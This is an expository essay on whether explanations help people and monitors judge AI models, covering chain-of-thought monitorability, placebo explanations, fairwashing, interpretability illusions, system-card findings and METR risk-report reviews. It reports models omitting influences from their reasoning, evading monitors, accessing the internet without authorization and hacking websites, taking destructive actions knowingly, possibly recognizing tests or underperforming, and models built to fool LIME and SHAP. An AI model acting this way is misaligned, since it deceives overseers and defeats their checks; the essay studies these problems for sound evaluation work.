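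*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data, they often write in their reasoning that they are doing so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answer would have missed 55.4 percent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

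CHIVE found similar omissions without planted hints. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, an effect of list position that a monitor could not have learned from the reasoning alone.

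The natural baseline for a monitor is another monitor that sees only the model's actions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers report how much misbehavior a monitor detects from the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both together. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but they use different tasks and measures, so the companies are hard to compare.

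OpenAI's agents engaged in unauthorized activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman also cite OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught this activity if the monitor had been running. That may well be true, but reading the agents' reasoning would have helped only if monitoring their actions alone would have missed the activity or caught it later.

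Results from older models may not hold for the newest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, even monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Davies and Bearman add that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible.

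OpenAI says that its concern about evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because Astra can do many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether the written reasoning is readable and covers every step needed for the answer. Coverage matters because even readable reasoning is of little use to a monitor if it omits the incriminating step.

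### When the evaluator can run the edit

The CHIVE paper raises a serious objection to its own test that also applies to the other prediction studies. The researchers know the right answers only because they changed the input and ran the model, and anyone with the same access could do that without an explanation. An auditor who suspects that parameter names affect the model's behavior can rename them and run the model again. Even a full CHIVE investigation costs only about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

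The researchers defend the test as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. Nobody can check a tool's answer to such a question, so they argue that failure on similar questions with known answers is a bad sign. This is reasonable, but the two kinds of question differ. An unspoken suspicion is missing from the transcript, and activation tools have most easily found such missing concepts in models with planted behaviors. CHIVE also barred predictors from steering the model or editing its activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The tools might therefore do better on the harder questions than they did in CHIVE, though no one has shown that they do.

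An explanation could also be useful by suggesting which edit to try. The CHIVE team examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural-language autoencoders to find the cause of a model's behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The team gave two older Claude models a description of each behavior and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Still, evaluators should check whether a capable model could guess the same hypothesis without the tool before crediting the tool for it.

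## Explanations that convince without informing

In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions about the model but hardly more accurate. Other experiments suggest that people may be responding to the mere presence of an explanation, or to how well it fits what they already believe. The explanation may also come from someone who wants a particular verdict.

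### Placebo explanations

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy a few pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60 percent agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94 percent agreed. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", 93 percent agreed, even though that is no reason to go first.

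Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested for the same effect in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

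| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were tiny, and one of the placebos did make a promise, telling users they would get the best result with the recommended meal. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

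Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Their participants judged whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Perhaps placebo explanations have more influence on people who have no opinion of their own, but nobody has tested this directly.

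A placebo effect is a problem for research even if it doesn't always appear. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation, because a gain over no explanation may have nothing to do with the explanation's content. The random heat maps in Lai and Tan's experiment and the fake explanations in the fraud study were placebo controls of this kind. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment in which people did better simply because they believed an AI was helping them. Welsch, one of the researchers, thinks that many studies may have favored AI systems for this reason.

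### The illusion of understanding

People tend to think they know how a bicycle works until they are asked to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion about a model.

Forty people supervised by video and 107 unsupervised crowd workers played private lenders. They looked at a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Colored shading showed how much each detail of a request raised or lowered the estimate. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

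| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on predicting its estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. By the end, the online group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanation.

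Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without explanations, so they can't say whether SHAP taught people anything. They do show that feeling you understand a model is poor evidence that you do. Members of a hospital's purchasing committee could get the same feeling from a supplier's demonstration of heat maps, and unlike the study's participants, they would probably never take a test of their understanding.

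### Data scientists and faulty data

An explanation is especially convincing when it matches what the reader expects. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. Participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. By the same logic, people would probably overestimate the accuracy of a pneumonia classifier whose heat maps highlight the lungs.

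People trained in machine learning have this problem too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Each used either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that people can read the model directly.

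The researchers had built common faults into the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Participants noticed 2.5 of six issues on average, but this overstates how well they spotted faults in the data. Two of the issues were questions about whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work and whether 20 errors are enough to suggest improvements. Most people answered those sensibly. The other four were faults in the data, and the 11 participants caught only 11 of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

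In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less willing to deploy it, and few people in any group wrote that they suspected a problem. Some made up reasons for what they saw. One participant, looking at genuine charts, approved of a model that gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

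That study had no group without a tool, so it could not show whether the tools caused any of the mistakes. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar data and a similar model. Two groups had charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive tools for editing cases and comparing groups of people.

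| Tool | Correct answers | Time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| What-If Tool (interactive) | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40 percent on average. The groups with tools scored barely higher, and they often picked the answer that looked most obvious from the chart.

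People in the group without tools could ask for up to five hints, and used about three on average. At least one hint contained an explanation chart of the kind the other groups saw from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that the charts contain nothing useful. The difference in time suggests instead that the charts made people stop looking too soon. People without tools were also far more likely to read the documentation and write their own code.

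### A bail model with race left out

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation leaves out what the reader would object to. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants, and their participants were law students with some knowledge of bail decisions. The students said a bail model must not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

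The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and neither of the features they wanted included. They also wrote three simpler rule sets to explain the model. Forty-one students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Students who trusted the model |
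|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

About ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

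When features are correlated, an explanation can imitate a model almost perfectly while naming the wrong features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a forbidden feature *x*₂ ≥ 0, and a permitted feature *x*₁ always has the same value as *x*₂. An explanation that gives the condition as *x*₁ ≥ 0 would get a perfect score for imitation. In real data, a postal code can partly stand in for race in the same way.

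The students were misled about which features the model used, but their way of judging it was also weak. If a court had adopted the most popular explanation as its model, most of the students would presumably have approved, even though 98.2 percent of its decisions would have been the same as the original's. Anyone worried about unequal treatment would learn more from counting how many defendants of each race the model labels as risky. The choice of features still matters, because the law may forbid the use of race and because the two models could agree less often in another state.

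### Suppliers with their own interests

A company that wants approval for a model has a reason to choose the explanation that makes the model look best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice, which they define as promoting the false impression that a model respects certain ethical values. Their program searches for simple rule lists that imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. On census and criminal records, it found lists that closely imitated the model and were considerably less unfair.

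They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions:

unfairness = | *P*(favorable given group A) − *P*(favorable given group B) |.

An explanation that closely imitates a model can still hide a gap in the model's approval rates. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule list meant to explain the model could approve 50 of each and show no gap, yet agree with the model on 90 percent of decisions (180 of 200). An auditor should therefore calculate the gap from the model's own decisions instead of from the explanation.

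Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that explanations that make an unfair model look fair carry over to people who were not in the original data, and to other models. Checking them against new cases may therefore fail to expose them. The researchers propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely imitate a model. If the range is narrow, a supplier has little room to choose a flattering explanation.

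A model can also be built to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP gave harmless-looking explanations for them. Both methods query a model on artificial variations of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. A model can behave differently on these variations than on real people, so an explanation can mislead even when a standard, unaltered program computes it.

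Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. They argue that a supplier in an adversarial setting can choose among many defensible explanations without cheating, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

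They describe four choices that affect the result:

- *The explanation method.* SHAP, LIME and two other methods gave markedly different scores for the same person and the same model.
- *The method's settings.* One example is how a counterfactual method measures the distance between two applicants. In a standard set of credit records with 20 features, every applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations.
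- *The model.* Two models of diabetes agreed on 94 percent of predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed.
- *The comparison data.* In a simple artificial example, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

A bank could have a respectable reason for each choice it makes in producing an explanation and still end up with the explanation that suits it. An outside expert could not prove that explanation wrong, because there is no correct one to compare it with.

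The argument is convincing for explanations of single decisions that the supplier selects, but it applies less well to narrow factual claims. If the supplier of a pneumonia classifier states that covering the marker never changes the output by more than 1 percent, the hospital can test that claim and find it false. Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial settings and expect explanations to remain useful for debugging and science. The relationship between a hospital and its supplier is partly adversarial, because both want accurate diagnoses but the supplier also wants to make a sale.

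### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers can fool themselves even when no supplier is involved. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe nearly doing so while studying BERT, an early language model. They used a common method, which is to pick a neuron, find the sentences that activate it most, and look for what those sentences have in common.

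The sentences that most activated one neuron depended on the dataset. On a question-and-answer website, they all asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only the sentences from the question-and-answer website would naturally have called it a song neuron.

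Two annotators then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing which groups were top-activating sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups from neurons, 14 percent of the random groups, and 82 percent of the groups from random directions in BERT's activations, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions. The patterns are therefore weaker evidence that individual neurons have meanings than the comparison with random groups alone would suggest. The neurons studied also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

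Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, but they differ from one collection to another. Some directions did track a word consistently across collections, so BERT may still have meaningful directions, but one collection of text isn't enough to identify them.

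They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This is still good advice for sparse autoencoder features, such as the refusal feature that stopped working on ordinary web text.

Researchers don't always agree about what counts as an illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that swapping part of a network's activations can make researchers think they have found where it stores a concept when they have not. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under the earlier paper's definition. They attribute that paper's practical examples to how the original researchers trained and evaluated their method. Both sides accept that a successful intervention needs further checks before it supports a claim about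 what the network represents.

### Fluent explanations from language models

An explanation written by a language model can persuade people because it is always available, usually supports the answer the model gave, and comes from a system that companies train partly to please its users. Sarkar (2024) argues that such texts are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect how the model produced its output, and that believing they do can cause significant harm.

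In *Critical or Compliant?*, readers mostly trusted reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, readers graded an AI's answers more leniently after reading an explanation.

The CHIVE experiments showed that explanations can also convince AI evaluators without informing them. A hospital that uses an AI agent for its audits would therefore still need to check whether a supplier's explanations sway the agent.

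### Thinking before reading the explanation

One remedy is to have people make their own judgment first. This seemed to work in the apartment-price experiments, where seeing the model's formula no longer did harm when people estimated each price beforehand. A radiologist could similarly record a diagnosis before looking at the classifier's flag and heat map.

Less demanding prompts have had mixed results. In Chromik's study, writing down how the model worked made supervised participants less confident, but had no significant effect on online participants, who worked alone and spent less time on it. The online group lost confidence only after seeing its test results. Organizations that rely on explanations could regularly test evaluators on cases with known answers and show them their scores.

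Interactive tools seem to be a poor substitute for having people commit to an answer that the explanation could then contradict. Exploring a tool takes effort but doesn't require that commitment. Kaur and colleagues expected interactive tools to encourage careful thought, but people found them harder to use than static charts and answered no more accurately.

### Explanations that give reasons for doubt

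Explanations can also make a model's weaknesses easier to see, as the self-contradictory explanations and the links to sources did in the 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that the form of the explanation matters too. Among people who saw charts with rearranged names, those with GAM charts were more skeptical of the model than those with SHAP charts. GAM users also read the charts more accurately, so people may notice problems more easily in charts they understand.

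However, someone can doubt a model's answer without knowing the right one, which may be why heat maps that highlighted bone helped clinicians so little when they used a biased model.

### Independent access to the model

The strongest protection is to let evaluators examine the model without relying on the supplier's account. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more participants a tool that let them ask how the bail model treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the result for students who saw its actual rules. The sample was very small and the tool was honest, but the result suggests that people ask good questions when they can.

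An examiner must be able to query a model to check whether the supplier's explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. For example, Slack's models decided real cases by race or gender alone, though their explanations looked harmless. A simple table of those decisions by group would have exposed the bias.

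Direct testing can fail if a company recognizes an auditor's queries and answers them differently from real ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that resist advanced manipulation as an open problem. Auditors can reduce the risk by collecting records of decisions about real people, if they can find out which group each person belongs to.

The examiner must also know what to look for. A table of results by race does not show whether a classifier relies on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. Bordt's advice to ignore explanations therefore goes too far if it includes those that examiners produce themselves. A hospital that can run the classifier on its own X-rays can still use heat maps to look for suspicious regions, and it can choose the method and settings itself before seeing the results.

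## How explanations fare in real audits and under the law

A model's builders are best placed to examine it with explanations they generate themselves. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organizations. They found that most explanation tools in use served engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The interviews predate today's language models, so this may have changed.

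Interviews can show who uses explanations, but they are weak evidence that the explanations help. The data scientists in Kaur's study were confident that they understood their charts but missed most of the faults in the data. They might well have told an interviewer that the tools worked.

Legal rules and audits of language models leave more detailed records. These often show what an evaluator concluded and why, but not what they would have concluded without the explanation.

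### Looking for unspoken awareness of a test

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about how it tested the model. In its cards, Anthropic uses interpretability partly for questions that a model's behavior can't settle, such as whether the model recognized a test without saying so. After the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also tried to measure how often a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested.

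*Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, the model's activations suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested. The card also breaks the results down by turn of the conversation.

| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
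| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the model's text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's text showed suspicion that it was being tested in 1.1 percent of turns, while its activations suggested it in 6.8 percent. The larger figure is hard to verify, because only the turns in which the model wrote about being tested have anything like an answer key. The activation method gave a clear sign in a little over a quarter of those turns (0.3 of the 1.1 percentage points). If it misses most of the suspicion that the model writes down, it could also miss much of what the model leaves out. Its false alarms can't be counted either, because there is no independent record of what the model recognized but didn't write.

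Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior", presumably because the other 71 percent of transcripts show how the model behaves when it takes the situation to be real. That inference holds only if the method rarely misses test awareness. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card also describes an experiment that inhibited the internal representations of test awareness. Such an experiment is easier to interpret because its result is a change in behavior, although, as with Sonnet 4.5, the intervention might suppress something else too.

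Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Mythos Preview. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the notes. *Section 4b*, a third page, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged some of them using features for deception, cheating and similar concepts. This is a sensible use of an SAE because a flag only has to direct someone to a transcript, which may then show whether anything went wrong.

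Claims about what a model knows are harder to check. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". A feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model recognizes that it is doing something wrong, or only because the text describes something people would call wrong. The tools Zhong tried on the car-buying models gave results that were ambiguous in the same way.

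The distinction could still matter to a developer. If the model doesn't recognize that deleting a file is forbidden, clearer instructions might be enough, but if it recognizes this and deletes the file anyway, it probably needs different training. The developer could test the first possibility without an SAE, by clarifying the instructions and counting the deletions.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that outsiders have no agreed procedure for checking such findings. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Even measuring a model's raw scores instead of its probabilities can change which components appear most important.

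Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether researchers ran the method on a meaningless baseline, reported the cases where it failed, and used interventions to test the correlations they found. These are good requirements, but while a reader of a system card can check whether Anthropic reports such tests, they can't repeat them without access to the model's activations.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

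METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has had more access than ordinary readers, though the amount has varied. In October 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models pose a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment makes explanations seem essential. The definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers any computation that could influence a model's output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical or otherwise objectionable. Anthropic adds that this understanding might come "via powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model could therefore be misaligned even if its output looks harmless. No tool can reliably observe such computations, so Anthropic has to argue from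 indirect evidence.

Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz writes that the models are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at keeping things out of their chains of thought, and at disguising their actions. A harmful plan would therefore probably appear in the text, where a monitor could find it. A model that recognized these tests might have hidden its abilities, but Mowshowitz thinks evidence from natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) is somewhat reassuring about this. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

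Of the two kinds of explanation in the argument, the model's written reasoning matters far more, because Anthropic expects it to expose a dangerous plan. The NLA evidence mainly supports the tests of whether a model could avoid writing such a plan down.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

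It makes sense to put more weight on limited capabilities than on excellent results in an alignment assessment, because a misaligned model that recognizes tests could produce the same results as a well-behaved one. A misaligned model might also fail difficult tasks on purpose, but it would have to do so consistently, across many tasks and in ordinary use, without writing anything that gave it away.

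Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they saw any evidence from activations only as Anthropic described it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

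Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt the monitoring. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until it did a large retrospective review after events at OpenAI. Anyone who argues that a monitor would catch a dangerous plan has to account for failures like this, even if the model's written reasoning is revealing.

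METR's earlier reviews also relied heavily on evidence other than explanations. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehavior and which the model might have distorted by recognizing tests. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Interpretability seems to have had a small part in Anthropic's case at the time, since a sabotage risk report by Anthropic listed it as "exploratory" work under the claim that the model could not undermine the assessment.

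The clearest case of an explanation helping METR comes from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of cheating.

Investigators can often confirm cheating by looking at what the model did. It is much harder to confirm that a model isn't holding back, because the evidence is that its reasoning shows no sign of it, and reasoning can leave things out. METR therefore also relied on the word of OpenAI, the company under review, whose answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the monitoring results weren't misleading.

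Giving an auditor more access doesn't always let the public check more. METR had drafts of the risk report and additional nonpublic evidence when it wrote its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It had still closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though that assessment was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which one is best.

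Judging by the reasons METR gave, its verdicts on risk would probably have been similar without tools that read activations. Removing the written reasoning might have mattered more, at least for GPT-5. Nobody repeated the reviews under those conditions. A developer could test the effect of interpretability findings fairly easily by giving two teams of reviewers the same file, with those findings removed from one copy. It would need some cases with known answers to learn which team judged better.

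### The reasons for a refused loan

A rejected loan applicant has much less access to the model than METR does. Under American rules from 1976, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". These must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the reasons.

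In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed the test for discriminatory effects from its lending rules. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty remained in force after both changes, as did the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race.

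Their case study examines a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group related data into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order, and average how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. This is a version of the method behind SHAP.
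3. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The lender must first choose the reference profile. Wells Fargo's researchers illustrated the method with a strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting supports using an applicant who only just qualifies. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show where it fell short. One of the regulator's examples also compares the refused applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a reference profile that only just qualifies, so in this case the legal setting determines which comparison the explanation should make.

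The setting doesn't determine how to handle two factors that matter only in combination. In an example from the case study, the model measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of default. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

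| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the maximum for approval. Improving either named factor alone would not get the loan approved, but improving either of the other two would. If the credit file overstated how much credit the applicant was using, correcting that entry would get the loan approved, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

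Ranking factors by the last column would solve this problem but create another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the earlier model, each would get a score of zero, and the notice might omit both. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right, because the rules require lenders to give the principal reasons but don't define how to divide a joint effect. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could therefore send different notices, and both could reasonably defend them.

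The applicant can check only part of the notice. Someone whose notice lists missed payments can look in their credit file and dispute a payment they actually made. But they can't find out whether missed payments were a principal reason, because the notice doesn't show how much each reason counted and they can't run the model on an altered application. A regulator with access to the model could check both the payment record and the reason.

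Congress also intended the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Expecting to have to justify a decision could deter a lender even if no applicant ever checked a notice. The deterrent is weaker if the lender can cite an innocuous reason instead of the real one, so Shanklin and colleagues think this purpose requires faithful explanations.

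Rejected applicants have received notices for decades, but we can't tell from these notices whether the reasons help, because every rejected applicant is supposed to get reasons. The law would still let a lender randomly assign rejected applicants to notices based on either column of the table, as long as both gave accurate principal reasons. The lender could then count how many people in each group found an error in their file or later qualified for a loan.

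### European rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring or hiring, to make a decision that significantly affects them. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right would begin to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems.

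The explanation has to come from the organization that used the system, which may have bought it and know little about how it works. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that software ranked the applications and that experience was the main element. The candidate could check whether the employer had recorded their experience correctly, but Article 86 doesn't give them access to the software to test the rest of the explanation. The right also covers only the uses in one of the Act's lists, and diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act. A patient assessed by a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal marker would therefore probably have no claim under this article.

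An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient.

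The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. This excludes explanations that are faithful but useless to the recipient, such as a printout of a neural network's parameters. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

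An explanation of what would have changed the result is better to demand than a list of important factors, because it could turn out to be false. If a company says that two more years at the same address would have changed the result, anyone who can run the assessment can change the address history and check. The customer usually can't run it, and waiting two years would prove little if the company had changed its model in the meantime.

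The ruling's treatment of trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could use that information to check whether the company's explanation matches the procedure it actually followed, even if the customer never sees the details.
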